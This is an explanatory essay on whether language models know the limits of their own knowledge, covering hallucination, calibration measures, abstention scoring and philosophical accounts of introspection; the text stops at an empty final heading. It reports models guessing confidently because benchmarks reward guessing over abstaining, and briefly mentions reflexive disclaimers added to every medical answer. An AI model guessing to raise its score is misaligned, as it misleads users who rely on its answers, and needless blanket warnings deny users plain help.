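# Functional metacognition in AI systems: whether models know the limits of their own knowledge and the reasons for them

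## What metacognition means for a language model

Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own cognitive states and the use of the result to control what one does. A student uses it when she rereads a chapter because she cannot yet explain it, as does a doctor who refers a patient because she recognizes that the case is outside her training. Researchers now apply the term to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these systems medical, legal and historical questions, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. It therefore matters whether a model can monitor, to any degree, its own epistemic state, meaning what it knows, what it does not know and what grounds it has on a given question.

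### How a model comes to hold facts

A language model is built from a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model goes through an enormous body of text, predicting each word from the words before it. After each round of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next words slightly more probable. Facts build up in the weights as a by-product, because a model predicts the word after "The capital of Peru is" better if its weights carry the fact. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can produce from its weights alone, without a search engine or a document to consult.

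Models learn facts gradually and unevenly during pretraining. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted invented facts into the pretraining text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each exposure raised the probability slightly, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. Varied wording also matters. In related work with synthetic text, models could answer questions about a fact only if pretraining had presented it in several phrasings. Adding facts after pretraining is harder. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews studies in which models learned new facts slowly from further training, which sometimes caused them to make false statements. In other studies it reviews, training on "A is B" did not teach a model that B is A.

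A model can also hold a fact and fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model, given the original passage up to a name or date, supplied that name or date in more than half of the gradable attempts. They counted a fact as known if the model met the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions, two in the direction of the source text and two in reverse. For example, a model may correctly say where the band Oasis played its first gig, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% when they answered immediately. When models wrote out intermediate steps before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts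 they had encoded but could not recall directly.

The strongest models encoded obscure facts at rates within a few percentage points of those for popular facts, but their recall of obscure facts was often more than 25 points lower. All these figures are for Wikipedia, which developers probably favour when they choose training text, so they can't be used to predict how well a model encodes or recalls a remedy that appears only in one regional survey.

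### Why an answer comes out either way

Next-word prediction does not make a model stop when it lacks a fact. After "was born on", a date is likely to come next whether or not the model's weights hold the right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call confident, plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

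In a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that pretraining pushes models towards such errors even when the training text contains no falsehoods at all. Their argument turns the model into a classifier. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The rate at which this classifier goes wrong then sets a floor under the rate at which the model generates errors:

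err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the misclassification rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution; pretraining tends to make it small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If no pattern in the training text separates true dates from false ones, the classifier does hardly better than chance, so err_iiv is close to one half and nearly every date the model generates will be wrong.

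The same reasoning leads to a rule for a simplified setting: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models make few errors on country capitals, which appear many times in any corpus. Facts about a local medicinal plant are much more like birthdays, because they seldom appear in the training text.

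A model that always output "I don't know" would escape the bound, but it would be useless as a model of text. Models have to learn abstention, which is declining to answer because of insufficient knowledge, in the next stage, post-training, when developers refine the pretrained model with human ratings and other feedback. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages abstention. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while abstaining scores zero. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

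The habit persists in some of the strongest recent models. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, reported in September that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions in its factual-recall benchmark and got 67.2% right, the highest accuracy it had measured until then. On the questions the model did not get right, it gave a wrong answer 72.6% of the time, rather than a partial answer or none. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of only 4% on the revised benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Developers can evidently train the habit largely away. It is less clear whether this gives a model the ability to assess its own knowledge, because a model that refused every question would get the best possible score, 0%.

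### Monitoring and control

The developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced the term metacognition in the 1970s. His everyday examples included noticing that A is harder to learn than B and feeling that one should double-check C before accepting it as fact. Most later work relies on a framework that treats noticing and double-checking as separate activities.

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides a cognitive system into two levels. The object level remembers or reasons, and the meta-level keeps a running model of what the object level is doing. The meta-level receives information from the object level, which is called monitoring, and sends it instructions to start, continue or stop an activity, which is called control. The object level has no model of the meta-level.

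Good behaviour needs both monitoring and control, and failure can come from either. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, students had to keep studying each item until they were sure of getting everything right in a later test, but they then recalled only 49%. Perhaps they misjudged how well they had learned the items, or perhaps they stopped before they were sure; we can't tell which from the score alone. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) applies the distinction to language models. A model might register that an answer is shaky and give it anyway, which is monitoring without control. A model has the reverse problem if it adds "please consult a doctor" to every medical answer, whether or not the answer is sound. To test whether monitoring and control are coupled, the battery adapts a procedure from memory research in which people answer a question and then decide whether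 to volunteer or withhold the answer. It measures how well the withheld answers coincide with the wrong ones.

Judgements about one's own knowledge also differ in timing. People judge their confidence in an answer after giving it. They make other judgements beforehand: how hard something will be to learn, how well they will remember what they have just learned, and whether they know something they can't recall at the moment, which psychologists call a feeling of knowing. A quiz contestant who hits the buzzer before she has the answer is acting on something like a feeling of knowing. Nelson and Narens report that people make this judgement fairly accurately, and faster than they can retrieve the answer. They also found that the judgements people make beforehand do not correlate highly with one another. If that is so in people, there is little reason to assume that a language model uses a single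 internal signal to answer every question about its confidence.

Engineers have built the loop outside the model. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a system that asks a model for a feeling-of-knowing judgement before it attempts a problem. A separate learned rule uses the model's self-assessments to steer its attempts. Kalai and colleagues tried a simpler method on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. This might work because a model that doesn't know an answer may give a different one each time, as with the three birthdays above. The method cut errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy, the usual headline figure, would have rejected it.

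The same researchers tested the models' own control by stating the stakes in the question. Models abstained more as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose. But when the penalty was three or nine times the reward for a right answer, all four models, working without the consistency check, scored below zero, worse than if they had answered nothing. As with the students, the fault could lie in the monitoring or in the control. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, judge the evidence for control to be weaker than the evidence for monitoring, because models often fail to use the monitoring signals that researchers can detect in them.

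### What "functional" adds

The word metacognition has no settled meaning for language models. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) found researchers using it for anything from simply revising a draft to assessing competence from internal representations. Functional metacognition is defined by what a system can do, with no claim about conscious experience. By this definition, a model has some metacognition if one of its states varies with whether it can answer correctly and also changes what it does next.

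Researchers already infer animals' confidence from their behavior. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) notes that rats wait longer for a food reward when they are more confident in a choice, a pattern that matches what humans and monkeys report explicitly. The analogue in a language model is the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. Studies consistently find that this implicit measure separates right answers from wrong ones better than the percentage a model states when asked. A stated percentage is itself generated text, and pretraining shaped it to be plausible, like any other text. Nelson and Narens recommended similar caution with people, treating introspective reports as an instrument whose accuracy and distortions have to be measured before it can be trusted.

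People presumably experience a feeling of knowing, but the functional definition does not require that a model does. Van Duijn and colleagues note that capacities such as metacognition can in principle exist without consciousness or sentience, so neither finding them in a model nor failing to find them would settle whether it has experiences. A model could also meet the definition without working internally as a person does. Human confidence is usually thought to rest on a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the state that produced the answer, and Steyvers and Peters doubt that language models form one unless a prompt or their architecture calls for it. Philosophers dispute how much of this a system needs before it counts as knowing its own mind.

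### The fever plant

Suppose that a user asks a chatbot whether a plant that people use in one rural region lowers fever. The model has no search tool. It replies that it is 30% confident that the plant does. Very different situations could lie behind this confidence score:

- The question is ambiguous. The local name may cover two species, or the user may have in mind a tea where the literature discusses an extract.
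- The answer is published, but the model did not learn it. Perhaps a trial appeared once, in a journal that hardly anyone quotes. (In a near relative of this case the weights do hold the result and the question fails to bring it out.)
- Nobody has studied the plant. The 30% may then be no more than a guess at how often folk remedies work, and a larger model could not look up what no one has found out. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research on guessing, makes the general point that some real-world questions have no available answer, whatever the model's size.
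- Researchers studied the plant and it has no effect. The model may carry a faint trace of their results, enough to pull the number below one half and too little to bring it near zero.

The user should do something different in each case. If her question was ambiguous, she should provide a photograph or a botanical name. If the answer is in a publication the model didn't learn, she should search the literature. If the plant is unstudied, searching will turn up nothing, and only new research could settle the matter. If it has failed in good trials, she should try another remedy. She can't tell which of these to do from the number 30% alone, even if the model is perfectly calibrated, so that claims it rates at 30% prove true 30% of the time.

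The plant may have gone unstudied because medical funders and journals took little interest in the region, or because early inquiries gave researchers no reason to continue. The lack of evidence means something different in each case, and a user told only that "there is no evidence that it works" could easily mistake neglect for a negative finding.

If a language model's confidence score matches or predicts its accuracy, does that amount to self-knowledge? And can the model identify why its knowledge is limited?

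## What a calibrated confidence score says and what it leaves out

A confidence score can be good because it matches how often the model is right, or because it separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers measure these properties separately because a score can have one in full and lack the other entirely.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers to which a model gives 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

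ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. Suppose a model gives 100% confidence to half of its answers and 40% to the rest, and gets 70% right in each half. With two bins, its ECE is 0.3. With one bin, its ECE is 0 because the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel.

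Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

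Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. Model A gives 70% confidence to every answer. Model B gives 95% to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 32.5% to the other 40, of which 13 are right. Both have an ECE of 0. Model A's AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison is a tie. Pairing each of Model B's 70 right answers with each of its 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,539 of these pairs (57 × 27), and the 522 ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,539 + 261) / 2,100, or about 0.86. A user of Model B can rely on the 60 high-confidence answers and check the other 40, while a user of Model A can't tell from the confidence scores which answers to check.

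A related measure, type 2 d′ ("d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people detect faint sights and sounds. "Type 2" means that the thing to detect is whether one's own answer is right. Choose a confidence cut-off. The hit rate is the share of right answers above it, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers above it. In the simplest version,

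d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. With a cut-off between Model B's two confidence levels, the hit rate is 57/70, the false-alarm rate is 3/30, and d′ is about 2.2. No cut-off separates any of Model A's answers from the rest.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) imagine someone who gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. The calibration is terrible, but anyone who knows the track record can read 99% as "wrong". No relabelling would fix Model A's scores. For this reason, Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, objects to choosing models by ECE. A model that gives 90% to everything, and is right 90% of the time, can have a better ECE than an overconfident model whose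 scores show which answers to trust.

A weakness of AUROC is that it depends partly on how good a model is at the task, because a model with clearer evidence for its answers also has more evidence for judging them. Servajean and Servajean therefore recommend meta-d′, which is the d′ that an ideal observer would need on the task to produce the model's confidence ratings. They divide it by the model's actual d′ on the task. A ratio of 1 means that the model used all the available information in its ratings, and a lower ratio means that it used only some of it. They tested GPT-5 and two other 2025 models on three tasks with two possible answers each, such as judging whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. All three models scored below 1 on every task. GPT-5's d′ on the missing-word task was more than double that of the other models, but its advantage in the ratio was inconclusive.

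The correction needs a task with two alternatives. Cacioli first applied it to open trivia questions, then dropped it because the ratio for such questions is near 1 by construction. Liu and colleagues' survey of metacognition still repeats the model rankings from Cacioli's earlier version, but those rankings are unreliable.

### Where the number comes from

The chatbot's 30% for the fever plant could come from any of three procedures, which need not agree.

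One procedure takes the score from the model's own probabilities. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If it has to answer yes or no, the probability of "yes" serves as a confidence score. For a longer answer, the score is the product of the tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often correct for length. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews this and other adjustments. The model also divides its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Lima" and "the city of Lima", so the probability of one wording can understate the model's confidence in the answer.

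Cacioli tested this kind of score, averaged over the tokens of each answer, on four small open models and 5,000 trivia questions. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.85, and the most accurate model had the lowest. The models with the most informative confidence also gained the most accuracy from abstaining on their low-confidence answers, while overall accuracy did not predict the gain. Four models are a small basis for a ranking, and the ranking changed between versions of the study. The automatic marker in an earlier version missed 53% of one model's right answers, largely because it failed to recognize answers inside longer sentences. With better marking, the model whose confidence had seemed the most informative fell to third place.

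Another procedure is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. If three of ten replies say that the plant works, that answer's score is 30%. With open questions, the software must first group replies that mean the same thing. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but ten replies take about ten times as much computation as one. Steyvers and Peters note that it resembles a theory of human confidence in which people feel surer the more the candidate answers that come to mind agree. However, agreement measures how stable an answer is, and a model that has picked up a popular misconception may repeat it every time and so get a high score.

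The remaining procedure is to ask the model for a number. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, found that GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B mostly gave values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance, and an ECE of 0.75. On trivia, its AUROC was 0.75 and its ECE was 0.41. Further training improved both measures a great deal, so these figures describe the models' default behavior, not a fixed limit. Newer models also use few numbers. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment with several models, including GPT-5.2, in which more than 75% of the scores on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three values. A scale of 0 to 20 produced more informative scores.

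Chatbot users normally see only a stated number or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure". If the number is 30%, they don't know whether the model's token probabilities, or how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, would also have given 30%.

### How training creates and damages calibration

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early test of whether calibration could lead to self-knowledge, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) studied pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities for the letters closely matched their accuracy, and calibration improved with size. Calibration also depended on the question format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because the models chose that option too rarely.

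The researchers then had the models assess their own answers. After answering a question, a model saw its answer again, labeled as a proposed answer, and had to say whether it was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" served as its confidence. On short-answer questions, this worked better when the model first saw several of its own attempts, which let it compare alternatives.

In a further experiment, they trained models to predict, before answering, the probability of answering correctly, called P(IK) for "I know". The training target was the share of correct answers among 30 sampled for each trivia question. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86. On other tasks, the same predictor's AUROC was 0.93 for arithmetic but only 0.61 for story completion, and its calibration was often poor.

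A correct P(IK) need not reflect knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time, so a score of 75% would be well calibrated even if the model had no idea which of its numbers were composite. Kadavath and colleagues also acknowledged that P(IK) might track how hard a question is for anyone, a possibility that later researchers took up.

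Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that pretraining should produce calibrated probabilities, using the δ from their bound on errors. If the statements whose probability in a model exceeds some threshold have a higher total probability in the model than in the training text, scaling their probabilities down slightly would bring the model closer to the text and reduce its training error, so training has not finished. The size of δ equals the slope of the training error under this rescaling, and the slope is zero at a minimum, so δ must also be zero there.

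This is a weak form of calibration. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that spread its probability evenly over all statements would also have a δ of zero, without knowing anything about the language. It would resemble Model A, or a weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day. Their bound also implies, oddly, that a pretrained model must be miscalibrated to avoid errors on facts it had no way to learn. For example, a model that always outputs "I don't know" avoids errors but is miscalibrated.

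Post-training often damages calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models looked badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that people rate highly. This training tends to concentrate probability on whatever earns the most reward. Dividing the models' raw scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities largely repaired the damage on three tests. The divisor is called the temperature, and values above 1 flatten the probabilities. At 2.5, a probability of 95% on a question with two options becomes about 76%. On such questions the correction leaves the order of the confidence scores unchanged, so it cannot alter AUROC. If the correction is enough to restore calibration, the model's scores still held the information and only their scale was wrong.

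OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show the same pattern on multiple-choice questions, with good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. The effect on discrimination is less clear. When Cacioli compared Llama 3 8B before and after post-training, AUROC on trivia questions fell from 0.85 to 0.83, but on a second set of questions the post-trained version's confidence was slightly more informative. This comparison covers one pair of small models from 2024, and Liu and colleagues regard the effect of post-training on metacognition as unsettled.

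### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models continue to guess because benchmarks mark answers only as right or wrong. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers this way and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its instructions may still lead graders to rate an abstention below a fair answer that contains invented details. Search tools reduce hallucinations but don't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever a search fails.

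Their remedy is to print the penalty in the question. The test tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. In the 2026 version of their work, Kalai and colleagues call such tests open-rubric evaluations and propose converting existing benchmarks to this form, since developers pay little attention to separate tests for hallucination.

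The rule shows what Model B's better discrimination is worth. If each model answers only when its confidence is above the threshold, they score as follows on the 100 questions:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | above 50% | 40 | 54 |
| 3 | above 75% | 0 | 48 |
| 9 | above 90% | 0 | 30 |

With no penalty the models tie, but once errors are expensive, Model A has to abstain on everything.

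Penalties would also change how current models compare. The September 2026 figures from Artificial Analysis imply that Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 67% of the questions correctly and about 24% wrongly. With a penalty of 1, it would score about 43 points per 100 questions. With a penalty of 3, it would score about −4, lower than a model that never answered. Gemini 4 Argon, whose 4% rate implies wrong answers to at most 4% of the questions, would lose at most 12 points to the larger penalty. This comparison is rough because Claude Fable 5.1 might have abstained more if the questions had announced a penalty, as the models Kalai and colleagues tested did.

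The argument explains a reluctance to abstain better than it explains bad confidence scores. A model could give its best guess and write "10% confident" beside it, and the number would not affect its score on a test that marks only the answer. Such tests might still distort confidence indirectly, if training on them concentrates probability on the best guess. Kalai and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require the model to state a probability. In what they call behavioural calibration, testers vary the penalty for wrong answers and check whether the model answers and abstains when it should.

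### Whether a good score is enough

There is a good case that the score is enough. If a hospital pharmacy using Model B decides that a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, it should use the 60 answers with 95% confidence and discard the 40 with 32.5%. The reason an answer is doubtful doesn't affect this decision, because when the stakes are fixed and the only choice is whether to use an answer, only its probability of being right matters. Probabilities are also easy to audit by comparing them with outcomes. A model's explanation of its own ignorance is harder to check and may only sound plausible.

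But the pharmacy usually has more than two options. It could search the literature, ask the person who sent the question what they meant, or ask a university to run a trial. Suppose that Model B's 40 doubtful answers fall into three groups, each with about a third of its answers right:

- For 20 questions the answer is in print, but the model did not learn it.
- Another 10 are ambiguous, because a local name covers two plants.
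- The last 10 concern plants that nobody has studied.

A search settles only questions with published answers, and asking the sender settles only ambiguous ones. Suppose either step deducts 0.1 points and, where it works, raises the chance of a right answer to 90%. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, an answer at 90% is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average. The 30 questions that the pharmacy can settle are therefore worth 18 points before these deductions.

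If the pharmacy knows only the 32.5% confidence score, its best plan is to search for all 40 answers and then ask about the 20 it doesn't find. Those 60 steps use 6 points and leave 12. If it has the same scores but also knows the reason for each low one, it searches 20 times, asks 10 times and skips the unstudied plants. That uses 3 points and leaves 15. The difference would be larger if each search used more points or if a pointless question annoyed the sender.

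Servajean and Servajean similarly argue that an AI system should ideally explain where its uncertainty comes from, so that the people working with it can judge whether and how they can reduce it. Liu, Chen and colleagues give the example of "What is the capital of this country?", which even a perfect model could not answer without knowing which country the user means. A gap in the training data is different, because further training or access to documents can fill it.

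Additional probabilities seem to be enough for the pharmacy to decide whether to search or ask a clarifying question, even if the model gives no reasons. Model B could report a 32.5% chance of being right now, a 90% chance after a search and a 32.5% chance after a clarifying question. The pharmacy could use these numbers to choose the easiest useful step, and could check each of them against outcomes. But to produce the numbers, the model must distinguish a published fact that it failed to learn from an ambiguous question, so it needs some knowledge of why it is uncertain. The numbers would also not be enough to decide whether to commission a trial. A search is as unlikely to succeed for a plant that researchers overlooked as for one that they dropped, but a funder would have much more reason to pay for a trial of the overlooked plant.

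## What it would take to know one's own epistemic state

A regular user of a chatbot can learn to predict its mistakes. She notices that it is reliable on Python and poor on dates, and after a few months her guesses may be as well calibrated as the model's own scores. Her knowledge of the chatbot doesn't give the chatbot any knowledge of itself. If a model's judgement "I don't know this" is to count as self-knowledge, it presumably has to do more than agree with the record. There are five plausible requirements:

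- The judgement is right item by item, not only on average.
- It is about this system and not about systems in general.
- It depends causally on the state it reports.
- It has content, meaning that it identifies what is missing and what kind of gap it is.
- It guides what the system does next.

Requiring confidence to be accurate item by item rules out Model A, which has 70% confidence in every answer. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy but doesn't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. Some researchers set a weaker requirement. Liu and colleagues cite a definition of "metacognitive confidence" as a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is correct. A model could have high confidence in this sense without any self-knowledge.

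Suppose next that two models are equally accurate overall, but only one learned from a regional botany journal that covers the fever plant. A confidence score that reflects how obscure a question is would be low for both models when they are asked about the plant, which would be misleading for the one that learned from the journal. Such a score can still be right most of the time, because questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for others. A high AUROC therefore doesn't prove that a model is judging its own knowledge.

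To test for causal dependence, one can change the state and see whether the judgement changes too. If a developer trains the model on the trial it had missed, and it now answers correctly but still reports that it doesn't know, the report must be based on something else, perhaps the wording of the question. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that even causal dependence is not enough. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, exceed a certain overall size. The rule could detect tampering reliably, but nothing in the system would represent the activations as altered. They require a second-order representation, which is a representation of another of the system's states. They compare this to reflection in programming, where a program can use the values in its memory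 and also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. This may be the right standard for the word "introspection", but it is stricter than a user needs if she only wants to know whether to trust an answer.

The same alarm would also fail her because it has hardly any content. By contrast, a person with a name on the tip of her tongue can tell that she is missing a name, that she has come across it before, and perhaps how it begins, so she has reason to keep trying to remember it.

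Action guidance is the most doubtful of the five conditions. A gambler may know exactly how poor his chances are and bet anyway, and we would say he lacks self-control rather than self-knowledge. But functional metacognition includes control by definition, and infants and monkeys can't be questioned, so an observer has little evidence except their behavior.

An outside classifier can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. Suppose an engineer trains a small program on a list of questions and a record of which ones a particular model answered correctly. The program reads the text of a new question and predicts whether the model will get it right. It may be accurate on individual questions, and because the record comes from one model, it can pick up that model's particular weaknesses. But if developers teach the model some botany, the predictions stay the same until someone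 updates the record. The program outputs only a probability, without identifying what the model doesn't know, and it affects the model's behaviour only if the engineer connects the two.

Singh and colleagues checked a claim about introspection by building classifiers that received only a pair of names from the input, such as "France" and "Rome". In the original experiment, models had to predict how strongly a fact they had learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, competed inside them with a false alternative in the prompt, such as Rome. On one measure with three categories, the classifiers were right 50% of the time, compared with 46% for Llama 3 70B, and 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' success was therefore not evidence that they had consulted anything internal.

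### Feelings of knowing as inferences

If we required too direct a connection between a judgement and the state it reports, people would fail too. In the 1960s the psychologist Joseph Hart proposed that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an item is in memory. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to a computer's directory of file names, which shows whether a file exists without anyone opening it, and argues that people have no such monitor. Someone who fails to recall an answer has still brought to mind associations with words in the question, related facts and fragments of the answer. In Koriat's accessibility model, the feeling of knowing is an inference from how much comes to mind and how easily. Even when asked only whether they know the answer, people normally start to look for it and judge by what comes to mind.

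The model explains both why the feeling of knowing can be accurate and why it can be wrong. What comes to mind is a good guide only if it is correct, and a person often can't tell whether it is. Koriat gives the example of a question asking which tiny principality lies between France and Spain. Experimenters traditionally moved on when someone said "Andorra", and asked about feelings of knowing only when someone said "Liechtenstein". The experimenters knew which answer was wrong, but the person who said "Liechtenstein" may have been just as sure as the person who said "Andorra". *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, a later test of the model using general-knowledge questions, confirmed that the more readily a question prompted answers of any kind, the stronger people's feeling of knowing was, whether or not they could recognize the right answer.

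A language model that judged its knowledge in this way would often misjudge whether it knows someone's birthday, because some date always comes easily. It would also report ignorance of facts that its weights hold but that the question doesn't bring out, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club. These errors make its judgments less accurate, but the causal condition could still hold if it allows indirect routes. The cues would have to come from the model's own attempt to answer, and not just from features of the question that any outside program could read.

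### Evaluating a performance and attributing a state

Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, argues that a system can monitor its own knowledge without understanding what knowledge is. Procedural metacognition, in her terms, means evaluating how one is doing at a mental task. Cues such as how long an answer takes to arrive produce feelings of ease or uncertainty that guide the decision to carry on or give up. Conceptual metacognition means judging oneself using beliefs and concepts, as in "I never learned the names of these plants".

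Young children seem to have procedural metacognition before they can report on it. In one study that Proust reviews, children aged about three and a half learned pairs of items and could skip questions in a memory test. When the researchers later made them answer every question, they did better on the ones they had accepted than on the ones they had skipped. In another study, children of the same age rated their confidence on a row of five smiling faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they didn't, but they looked longer at the high-confidence faces when they had remembered correctly. Another experiment found no correlation between how well three-year-olds used the option to skip and how well they understood that other people can hold false beliefs.

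Critics reply that skipping hard questions isn't metacognition. In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Langland-Hassan observes that this depends on what one thinks metacognition requires, and that the philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist Josef Perner require thoughts about one's own mind that use concepts of mental states. Proust objects that this requirement settles by definition a question that research should decide.

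The distinction is useful for language models whichever side is right about the word. A model's word probabilities have an advantage over its stated percentages, which at least resembles the difference between the children's gazes and their ratings. Even an accurate procedural signal has little content. A feeling of difficulty can make a system stop, but it doesn't include a reason. To distinguish a plant that nobody has studied from one whose trial it never learned about, a model needs something closer to concepts of what researchers have published and what it could have missed.

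### Looking outward

The philosopher Gareth Evans noticed that people seldom look inward to find out what they believe. *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020), a review essay, quotes his example. If someone asks you, "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?", you attend to the same things, presumably armies and alliances, as you would if they asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look through the question about the mind to the question about the world.

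Alex Byrne later turned the remark into a rule. *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, a 2011 essay by the philosopher Gertler, quotes it as "If p, believe that you believe that p." To follow the rule, a person must first conclude that p, and by then she believes it, so the rule doesn't lead her into error even though many things are true that she doesn't believe. Gertler objects that considering whether p may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. Someone who has never wondered whether her street has an even number of houses can count them and form a view, but she learns nothing from this about what she believed before.

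When a user asks whether it can solve a problem, a language model could similarly try the problem and say yes if it gets an answer. This may be self-knowledge, or it may be a way to answer the question without it.

Trying to answer a question can be a legitimate way to judge whether one knows the answer. If Koriat is right, people's feelings of knowing also rest on a small-scale simulation of the search for an answer. And as Evans pointed out, a judgement about oneself can be sound even if one reached it by attending to something else.

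But transparency is an account of belief, and belief is easier to establish than knowledge. If a model considers when Kalai was born and settles on 3 July, that may show what it believes, but it doesn't show that the model knows the date. How informative an attempt is depends on whether success is visible. A completed sudoku proves that the model could complete it. After an attempt at a birthday, the model has a date, but it has learned something about itself only if it also considers how the attempt went, for example whether repeated attempts agree or whether supporting facts turned up. That would be an evaluation of its own performance in Proust's sense, and a modest kind of self-knowledge. If the model merely produces an answer and infers that it was able to answer, it hasn't established whether it knows the date.

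The method has limits even where success is visible. A system that must choose which of a hundred day-long problems to attempt can't start by attempting all of them, so it needs to judge from a brief or partial try. Gertler's objection also applies, because a model that reasons for an hour may work out something it did not know when the user asked. A failed attempt also doesn't show why the model lacks the answer, since it may fail in the same way for a plant nobody has studied and for one whose trial it never learned. Singh and colleagues add that a model which predicts its own behaviour by running through it has access to its own workings, but need not represent them.

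### Belief, knowledge and the user who is wrong

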